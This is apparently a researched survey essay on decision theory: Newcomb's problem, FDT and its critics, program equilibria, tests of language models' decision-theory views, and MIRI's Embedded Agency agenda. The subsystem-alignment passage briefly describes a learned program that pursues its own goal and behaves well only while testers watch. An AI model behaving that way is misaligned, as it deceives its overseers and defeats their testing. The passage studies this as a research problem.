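The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

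Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act with the highest expected value, weighing each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its act would cause, and its choice cannot change what the predictor has already put in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The agent therefore takes both boxes and, since the predictor usually foresaw this, typically leaves with $1,000.

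An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Likewise, the predictor's model of the agent will nearly always reach the same conclusion as the agent. If the function's output were "one box", the model's output would probably have been "one box" too, so the agent calculates the same figures as under EDT and takes one box.

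EDT and FDT recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Assume for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Under EDT, smoking is then worth $11,000 and abstaining is worth $990,000, as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent abstains. An agent following FDT smokes, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning and would be there whatever the agent's decision function output.

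FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in a third case, in which both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes, while FDT recommends taking only the one with the million.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Newcomb with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Smoke | Two boxes |
| EDT | One box | Abstain | Two boxes |
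| FDT | One box | Smoke | One box |

The entry for EDT and smoking is open to dispute. Some philosophers argue that an agent would notice its craving before choosing, so smoking would give it no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that this version of EDT smokes, but pointed out that it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### From the forum to *The Journal of Philosophy*

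FDT grew out of two theories from LessWrong. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory there in 2009, and Yudkowsky wrote up timeless decision theory in 2010. In both, the agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of a computation. Dai's agent also uses its prior to pick the best policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and follows that policy whatever it then sees. It therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, because only agents with that policy are likely to see the million.

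MIRI's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cited a LessWrong post and Yudkowsky's manuscript alongside articles from philosophy journals. In October 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares posted a paper that named the family of theories "functional decision theory" and credited several academics, including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn, with similar ideas. They revised it in May 2018, but it seems never to have appeared in a journal, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) still cites the preprint.

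The second paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020. Benjamin Levinstein is the philosopher who later found faults in the probes meant to detect what language models believe. The title refers to a problem in which Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. An agent that follows CDT can't settle on a city, because once it chooses one, it has reason to think Death will be there and so prefers the other. Levinstein and Soares added new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and offered FDT as a solution to both sets. The article has since entered the ordinary literature. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), for example, cites it with works by Allan Gibbard, William Harper and James Joyce on the controversy over Newcomb's problem.

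Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the first paper, explained why it was rejected in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post containing much of his report. The paper had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz recommended another, but the editors rejected the paper. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work and didn't support its main claims with coherent arguments. He complained, for instance, that it ignored Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory, both of which closely resemble FDT. Schwarz denied that the authors' position outside academia had counted against them. He wrote that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and that this paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of work.

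A co-author from the field can often fix these faults, and the paper with such a co-author was accepted. The two papers argue in different ways and probably had different referees, so the comparison is imperfect. But it fits the pattern of the 2016 reviews, in which the MIRI paper with an expert co-author did best.

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Schwarz's central objection was that the theory itself requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. The agent's decision function has one correct output for each problem, just as 6288 + 1048 has one correct sum, but to compare its options, the agent has to suppose that the function gave some other output. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say how to work out what would follow from that supposition, and named this as the main open problem.

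In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the agent reasons this way and supposes that its function outputs "two boxes", it can conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. The agent would also be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while believing something they refute, so its beliefs would break the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed they could adapt Joyce's standard mathematical justification for CDT, but that justification assumes coherent beliefs.

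Schwarz wondered why they hadn't chosen an easier supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Agents of that kind could exist, so the supposition isn't impossible.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar objection in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019). He posted the critique on LessWrong because academics had said so little in public about a theory that the forum took very seriously. He wrote that without an account of these suppositions, FDT was only "a promissory note".

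Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who later worked on bounded inductive rationality, replied at length beneath the post. He pointed out that logical induction largely answers the worry about the laws of probability, but said that so far it had produced only something closer to EDT. He called the remaining difficulty "so grave as to seem (to me, at present) to be damning" if some other approach could avoid it. He doubted that any could, because a causal agent that is a computer program must also ask what would happen if its program gave a different output, and that program is a mathematical object too.

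That is a good reason for AI designers to work on the problem, but it doesn't fill the gap in FDT. The critics and the theory's best-known defender largely agree on this.

### When two systems run the same algorithm

FDT also depends on which other systems count as running the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when a familiar calculator would not. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign marks positive numbers in that country, but different things if it means what it means here. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct, so MacAskill concluded that there is no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm.

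Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's decision procedure. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and a predictor relies only on the agent's nationality. If she does better than chance and the prizes are large enough, this is still a Newcomb problem. But the link she relies on looks like the statistical one in the smoking lesion case, so an agent following FDT should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thought this would be true of most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate FDT.

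He also described a series of cases in which the lesion gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point the right choice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, though nothing important seems to change there.

Demski's reply to the last argument was fairly strong. An agent that takes the better of two options will switch abruptly when their values cross, whatever theory it follows, and this happens under CDT too when the agent is unsure what causes what. On nationality, he suggested that two-boxing might sometimes be correct, and that in other cases there could be a partial link. If a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale that the agent also grew up with, then supposing that the agent chose differently means supposing that those Scots did too. He conceded that the question of sameness was a big challenge, but thought that any theory on which minds are computations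 would have to answer it.

The objection is weaker in one common case for AI systems, that of two copies of a program receiving the same input, because they run the same algorithm under any reasonable description. It still applies to two models that different companies trained on overlapping data, and most of the interesting cases are like that.

### Blackmail and the bomb

FDT's verdicts have provoked the sharpest disagreement. In one of Schwarz's cases, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and will never be in such a position again. An agent following FDT refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz called such recommendations "insane", since this person is already being blackmailed.

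MacAskill's example is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated the agent long ago, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She left a note saying she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from its choice. An agent following FDT would take Left and burn to death.

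Judged by the probabilities before the agent sees the bomb, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. An agent with that policy meets a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent with a policy of taking Right always pays $100. MacAskill replied that the agent can see the bomb. He proposed a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the one with the best result.

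Demski compared the agent to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. In his view, a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and a theory should be judged over all the cases that process produces. Another commenter admitted that a form of the argument works against updateless theories. If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about their own fate would then take Right, since the simulation will end either way, but updateless theories can't represent that kind of selfishness.

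The disagreement over these cases reflects a dispute about how to measure success. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that FDT is better because its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz granted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare how the theories do in each problem, regardless of how the problem arose. Followers of CDT generally do better by that measure. He also described a problem that he thought FDT failed on either measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, knows that they would make his life miserable, and believes that his father followed FDT in the same position. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them, and he is miserable.

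Both critics thought they could explain the appeal of FDT without adopting it. Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory, cares about others, and is too proud to pay blackmailers. MacAskill would assess acts and characters separately, so that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates.

Neither side can prove its standard from premises that the other accepts, as Schwarz himself said. Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems but couldn't define fairness. Demski agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" there, and suggested a class of single-player games in which the updateless policy is best by definition. The argument was still going in June 2026, when the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reported that nearly all philosophers who sympathise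 with the LessWrong community think the community makes frequent errors, especially in decision theory.

FDT's critics rejected it because its central operation is undefined, which is a real weakness, and because they found its advice unacceptable, which is a matter of judgment. Philosophers have disagreed over such judgments in Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Hostility to theory can't explain FDT's reception, since its critics work with abstract arguments for a living and MacAskill meant his post as a sign of respect.

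### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists and economists came to similar questions through program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Between 1984 and 2004, four authors working on these games described the same way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the text of the opponent's program is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Neither player then gains by switching to another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile, because an extra space in one program makes both defect.

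The robust cooperation result that LaVictoire and others developed on LessWrong removes this weakness. Their simplest program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. This conditional statement is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate. Both programs therefore cooperate, no matter how differently they are written. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version for programs with limited computing power in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

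The subject gained an academic sponsor in Vincent Conitzer, a co-author of the theory of bounded inductive rationality. He was already prominent when he took it up. Carnegie Mellon University, which recruited him to lead its new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, noted that Duke had promoted him straight from assistant to full professor in 2011. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the lab began with $500,000 from that foundation and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Conitzer said that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human ones, and that many intuitions about games and decisions then start to fail.

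### Newcomb's problem for machines that learn

The first of these questions to reach a main conference did so in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and two colleagues, at NeurIPS in 2021. Conitzer was not an author, and apparently none of the four was a professor. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, in settings where the reward depends on the agent's general policy as well as on its act. In their example, a self-driving car may prevent accidents on any given day by driving carefully, but once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

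In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor knows the frequency x with which the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 10x + 5. The agent's average reward is therefore x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x, which reaches its maximum of 10 when the agent always takes one box. But many learning algorithms estimate the value of each act separately, and at every x they find that two-boxing pays 5 more. If such an agent settles on a policy, it always takes two boxes and receives 5.

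Bell and colleagues proved in general that these agents can converge only to "ratifiable" policies. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no other act would do better than the ones it selects. Philosophers had long discussed ratifiability as a possible requirement of rationality. In the Damascus problem the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, and a common type of learner, which nearly always takes whichever act looks best, never converges to it. The result depends on the predictor responding to the policy. If she foresaw each individual act with fixed accuracy, the problem would reduce to an ordinary one.

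The theorem has since motivated *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests another kind of agent on Newcomb-like problems. The theorem is also some of the best evidence for the poor-fit explanation. NeurIPS accepted the paper containing it once the question was about how standard algorithms behave, and nobody had to settle which decision theory was right.

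### Cooperation between similar agents

Real agents can seldom read each other's code or be sure they are exact copies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces the code with a single number that measures how different the two agents are. The 2022 paper, whose authors include Caspar Oesterheld, Conitzer and Roger Grosse, appeared at NeurIPS in 2023.

In the main example, players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player submits a threshold and observes a difference equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. A player cooperates if that difference is no greater than its threshold. If both submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and get 3.

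Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so this player defects when its random number is above 0.8, or 20% of the time. The other player, whose threshold is still 1, defects when its random number is above 0.9, or 10% of the time. In this game, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, and gains 3 when the other cooperates. The first player therefore gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from the other's, so becoming less similar to its partner leaves it worse off.

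The paper proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, one number can support every outcome that full access to the code can. It also avoids the argument between CDT and EDT, because the players are people who choose which agents to submit, and their choices cause the agents' behavior.

To test whether learning algorithms would discover such equilibria, the researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version of the dilemma, where full cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs with ordinary training, the networks ended up at or near mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.8. The networks cooperated less as they continued training against each other.

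This paper had both senior co-authors and experiments, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered to reviewers. The paper by Bell and colleagues suggests that a professor wasn't essential. Conitzer added a continuing programme with funding and students. But he sponsors work on the questions around FDT rather than FDT itself, and when his group returned to the subject in 2026, the theory appeared in a footnote.

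### What language models choose

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on commercial systems in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma after reading that their similarity to the other player was some figure between 0% and 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, an older model, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but never cooperated at 100%.

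The models' written reasoning suggests that most of those that cooperated did so to raise their own payoff, treating the other player's choice as linked to theirs. But their choices depended little on which test had produced the similarity score, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. The percentages are rough because each setting had only ten samples.

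Other tests ask models for their opinions. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found in June 2025 that all the leading models would take one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reported that models from early 2026 one-boxed in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the lesion problem, the combination that FDT recommends. The largest test is DTBench, for which Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions have correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories, and another 130 ask which theory it agrees with. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models lean further towards EDT.

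However, DTBench seldom distinguishes EDT from FDT. Emery Cooper reviewed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, and judged that the two theories differed in substance on only two. But when asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 in a 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*.

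The same experiment shows that such answers prove little. The researchers trained another model, Kimi K2.6, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned 1 point each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earned 2 and the other player lost 1. Kimi produced 16 answers to each problem, and the training scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though all 16 would score higher if they all cooperated than if they all defected. Bell and colleagues had described much the same problem.

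The training changed Kimi's stated views as well as its choices. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. It said that cooperating with a twin is irrational in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The researchers had designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and commercial training may have a much weaker effect. But if so little training can change a model's answers about CDT, the unanimous votes for FDT may also reflect the models' training data, including two decades of argument about Newcomb's problem on LessWrong and its predecessors.

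## Embedded agency: from a forum series to a Google research paper

Between 29 October and 8 November 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published six posts on LessWrong that recast most of MIRI's agenda as the single question of how an agent can reason and act well when it is part of the world it is trying to change. They released the combined text as a preprint in February 2019. LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* index calls the series the canonical explanation of the idea, but "not a fully formalized research agenda". Seven years after the posts, a team at Google built a mathematical theory of interacting agents around the idea.

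The preprint *Embedded Agency* introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can damage his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and the facts she has to reason about include her own choices.

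AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, resembles Alexei. It stands outside its world, sends in actions and gets back percepts (observations and rewards). Its definition also assumes it can consider every candidate environment in full. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the problems that arise without these assumptions into four overlapping groups: decision theory, world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

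### The five-and-ten problem

Alexei can decide what to do by working out what each button press would lead to. Emmy may know herself well enough to predict her choice, and then she has to work out what would follow from an action she won't take. That result is undefined in ordinary probability theory, because calculating the expected result of an action she is certain not to take involves dividing zero by zero.

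An agent that relies on proofs can make a stranger mistake. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

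With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though its procedure looks safe. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and in logic a false statement implies anything.
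3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this argument.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Each of these steps is correct. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5, and further thought doesn't help. Löb's theorem, which also allows the programs in LaVictoire's robust cooperation result to cooperate, here leads the agent to a bad choice.

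Demski and Garrabrant considered several repairs. One is for the agent to act on the shortest proof it finds, which works in this simple world but fails in a complicated one. Misleading proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so the agent finds a misleading one first. Another is for the agent to allow for hardware faults. But if it thinks only a cosmic ray could make it turn right, it will expect a right turn to come with damaged circuits and other disasters, and will keep turning left for a bad reason.

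Another repair is to make the agent sometimes act at random and learn from the results. The theory of bounded inductive rationality later used a related idea, requiring an agent to test a promising hypothesis before rejecting it. But random trials show only what happens when an agent acts unpredictably. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might be profitable because nobody could foresee it, but the interviewer would not hire an agent with a settled policy of stealing. An agent that learned from the random theft would wrongly conclude that such a policy is profitable.

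Being predictable to others causes trouble even when the agent's reasoning is sound. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 each time she draws one, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. She does best by committing in advance to hide the card, even when it is low. Dai's updateless decision theory recommends this, but it requires an agent to foresee every situation at the start, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

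### World-models, successors and parts

A Bayesian learner works best when one of its hypotheses is true. If its world is too large for it to describe in full, none of them will be. Some guarantees still hold. For example, if a learner gives a hypothesis an initial weight of 1/1,000, its total prediction error will never exceed that hypothesis's error by more than about 10 bits, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

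Other guarantees fail. Suppose someone keeps tossing a fair coin, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time or that it does so one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Heads and tails will keep overtaking each other, so the learner will swing forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other. Demski and Garrabrant also put logical uncertainty and ontological crises in this group.

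Robust delegation covers the trust problem that MIRI called Vingean reflection, and the problem of giving a successor the right goal. The second is hard because a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways this happens. Choosing the option with the highest score also selects for errors that inflated the score. The usual relationship between the measure and the goal may not hold at extreme scores. The measure may be correlated with the goal without causing it, as umbrellas are with rain. Finally, an adversary may manipulate the measure.

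Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a partial remedy. It starts from a set of plans whose scores are fairly accurate on average and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f. If the average error across the set is at most c, the plan it picks is overrated by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 1 point, that limit is 10 points when choosing from the top 10% and 100 points when choosing from the top 1%. But designers still need some other way to find such a set, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

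Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside the agent. A search through many possible programs may turn up one that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only while its testers are watching. Demski and Garrabrant showed the limits of testing with a simple case in which designers want a program that only ever prints 1, but can't understand its code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a long time and then print 0. The longest such delay grows with program length faster than any computable function, so no practical amount of testing can rule out a late failure. This is a worst case, and designers who can examine a program's internals are in a better position.

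### What a reviewer could assess

*Embedded Agency* calls itself an informal survey and contains no new theorems, algorithms or experiments. It credits the five-and-ten problem to a 2013 note by Benya Fallenstein and a 2017 forum post by Garrabrant, and about two in five of its references are blog or forum posts. A conference reviewer could check its arguments and judge its writing, but would mainly have to decide whether it raises the right problems. ICLR's organisers describe judgments of that kind as a matter of taste.

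Demski and Garrabrant also presented the problems as an intellectual puzzle instead of making the usual case for significance. They worried that developers would build powerful systems while relying on confused basic concepts, but said they did not expect those systems to fail through being "bad at counterfactuals". They compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. This is a reasonable way to describe early theoretical work, but it gives a reviewer no practical failure to look for and no test of progress. The paper is more than thirty pages long and includes cartoons, so it was probably never meant for a conference.

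### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

One part of the subject already had a solid result. Games are a natural setting for studying agents that are part of each other's worlds, because each player tries to predict others who are trying to predict it. If two programs do this by simulating each other, neither program will finish running.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. Usually it can't answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can. A query names a program, an input for it and a probability p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle, and it outputs 0 or 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define the oracle by two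 rules:

- If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In every other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the first rule would make q equal to 1, and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the second rule would make q equal to 0, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be one half, where neither rule applies. With a threshold of 70% instead, the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 30%. A logical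 inductor handles sentences about their own prices in a similar way.

Leike and colleagues gave a procedure for finding a reflective oracle, which the original existence proof had not done. At stage k, the procedure guesses the oracle's answers to the first k queries, as probabilities in steps of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs for k steps to check for violations of the rules, then either refines the guesses at the next stage or goes back and changes them. There are only finitely many guesses at each stage, so every answer eventually settles. Nobody can tell when this has happened, and the procedure is far too slow to use, but it shows that reflective oracles can be approximated. AIXI has no comparable result unless one accepts slightly suboptimal actions.

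### Agents with a grain of truth

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game can learn to predict each other. Each player must play its best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs must give some positive probability to the strategies the others are using, a condition called a grain of truth. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

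The grain of truth condition is difficult to satisfy. Suppose the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such beliefs is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. Adding that response changes both players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, so the problem returns. AIXI has the same problem. Its hypotheses cover every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of them describes a world that contains another AIXI. In 2009 Hutter listed finding a large class of strategies with a grain of truth as an open problem in his field.

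Leike and colleagues solved the problem with the class of all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can generate. This class also contains a Bayesian mixture of its environments. They then had to show that such a program can choose the best action. Suppose action A is worth 0.8 and action B is worth 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. The oracle must answer 1, meaning yes, so the agent takes A. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but either choice is then optimal. The programs an ideal agent considers therefore include itself and the other ideal agents in its world.

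Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies if the players know the game and know that the others are Bayesian too. Otherwise, ideal Bayesian agents can keep using poor strategies forever. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins show the same face and the other wins when they differ. Suppose the first player keeps repeating the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three, though it could win every round by always playing heads. If each player starts with a strong belief that any change to its own pattern would bring zero reward forever, neither will ever test that belief.

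An agent can avoid this by Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents explore well enough, as they do with Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing close to its best response approaches 1. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

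UAI accepted the paper although none of its authors was a professor. Like logical induction, it shows that MIRI's researchers could publish in specialist venues. Unlike most of MIRI's work, it addressed a problem that game theorists had stated more than twenty years earlier, so reviewers did not have to be persuaded that the problem mattered.

### Hutter and the failures of AIXI

Marcus Hutter has come closer than any other senior researcher to sponsoring this part of embedded agency. He stated the grain of truth problem for agents like AIXI, supervised Leike's doctorate at the Australian National University, and commented on the 2016 paper. He returned to the subject with Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, who also writes about AIXI on LessWrong.

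The simplest way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts, using one simplicity prior over the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) called this agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They examined the criticism, usually assumed without proof, that joint AIXI could never learn to predict its own actions because they are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses.

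Wyeth and Hutter imagined an adversary choosing the actions in a world where the reward always equals the action just taken. A person would soon notice the pattern, but the researchers showed that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero, while AIXI's predictor keeps this probability above a fixed positive number.

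The failure is narrower than the criticism. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor learns to predict every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, even when an adversary chooses the actions. The sequences that cause the failure are also uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose them. It is still not known whether joint AIXI would behave badly when choosing its own actions.

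Wyeth and Hutter thought the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles was an excellent approach and "perhaps underappreciated". They saw its main limitation as still assuming unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Later in 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* used the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

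### An agent that predicts its own actions

The largest work on the subject, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), came from Google that November. It aimed to develop a theory of learning for agents that must both cooperate and compete. Twelve of the thirteen authors belonged to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, including James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the project's supervisors. The thirteenth author, Hutter, was by then at Google DeepMind.

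Standard reinforcement learning uses past data to improve an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent's environment will stay the same. This assumption fails when the environment contains other agents that are also learning. The agent must then predict how they will change, while they make predictions about it. Meulemans and colleagues concluded that the agent should include itself in what it predicts.

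In the Google paper, a universe is a complete description of an agent and its environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds beliefs about environments and revises them when it perceives something, while the paper's embedded agent holds beliefs about universes and also revises them when it acts. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do, as in evidential decision theory.

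The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The table below gives two possible sets of beliefs about what will happen.

| The agent | The other player | If they are probably similar | If they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 45% | 25% |
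| Cooperates | Defects | 5% | 25% |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5% | 25% |
| Defects | Defects | 45% | 25% |

With the first set of beliefs, if the agent cooperates, there is a 45 in 50 chance that the other player does too, so it expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it defects, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. It therefore cooperates. With the second set, it expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects. The agent should cooperate whenever the chance that the other player will match its choice is above 75%. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the other player is an exact copy, that chance is 100%.

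Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by how much information the agent's policy carries about its environment, which includes the other players. In the table, the link is about half a bit for the similar players and zero for the unrelated ones. They prove that an embedded agent whose initial beliefs contain no such link behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so the new behaviour depends entirely on those initial beliefs.

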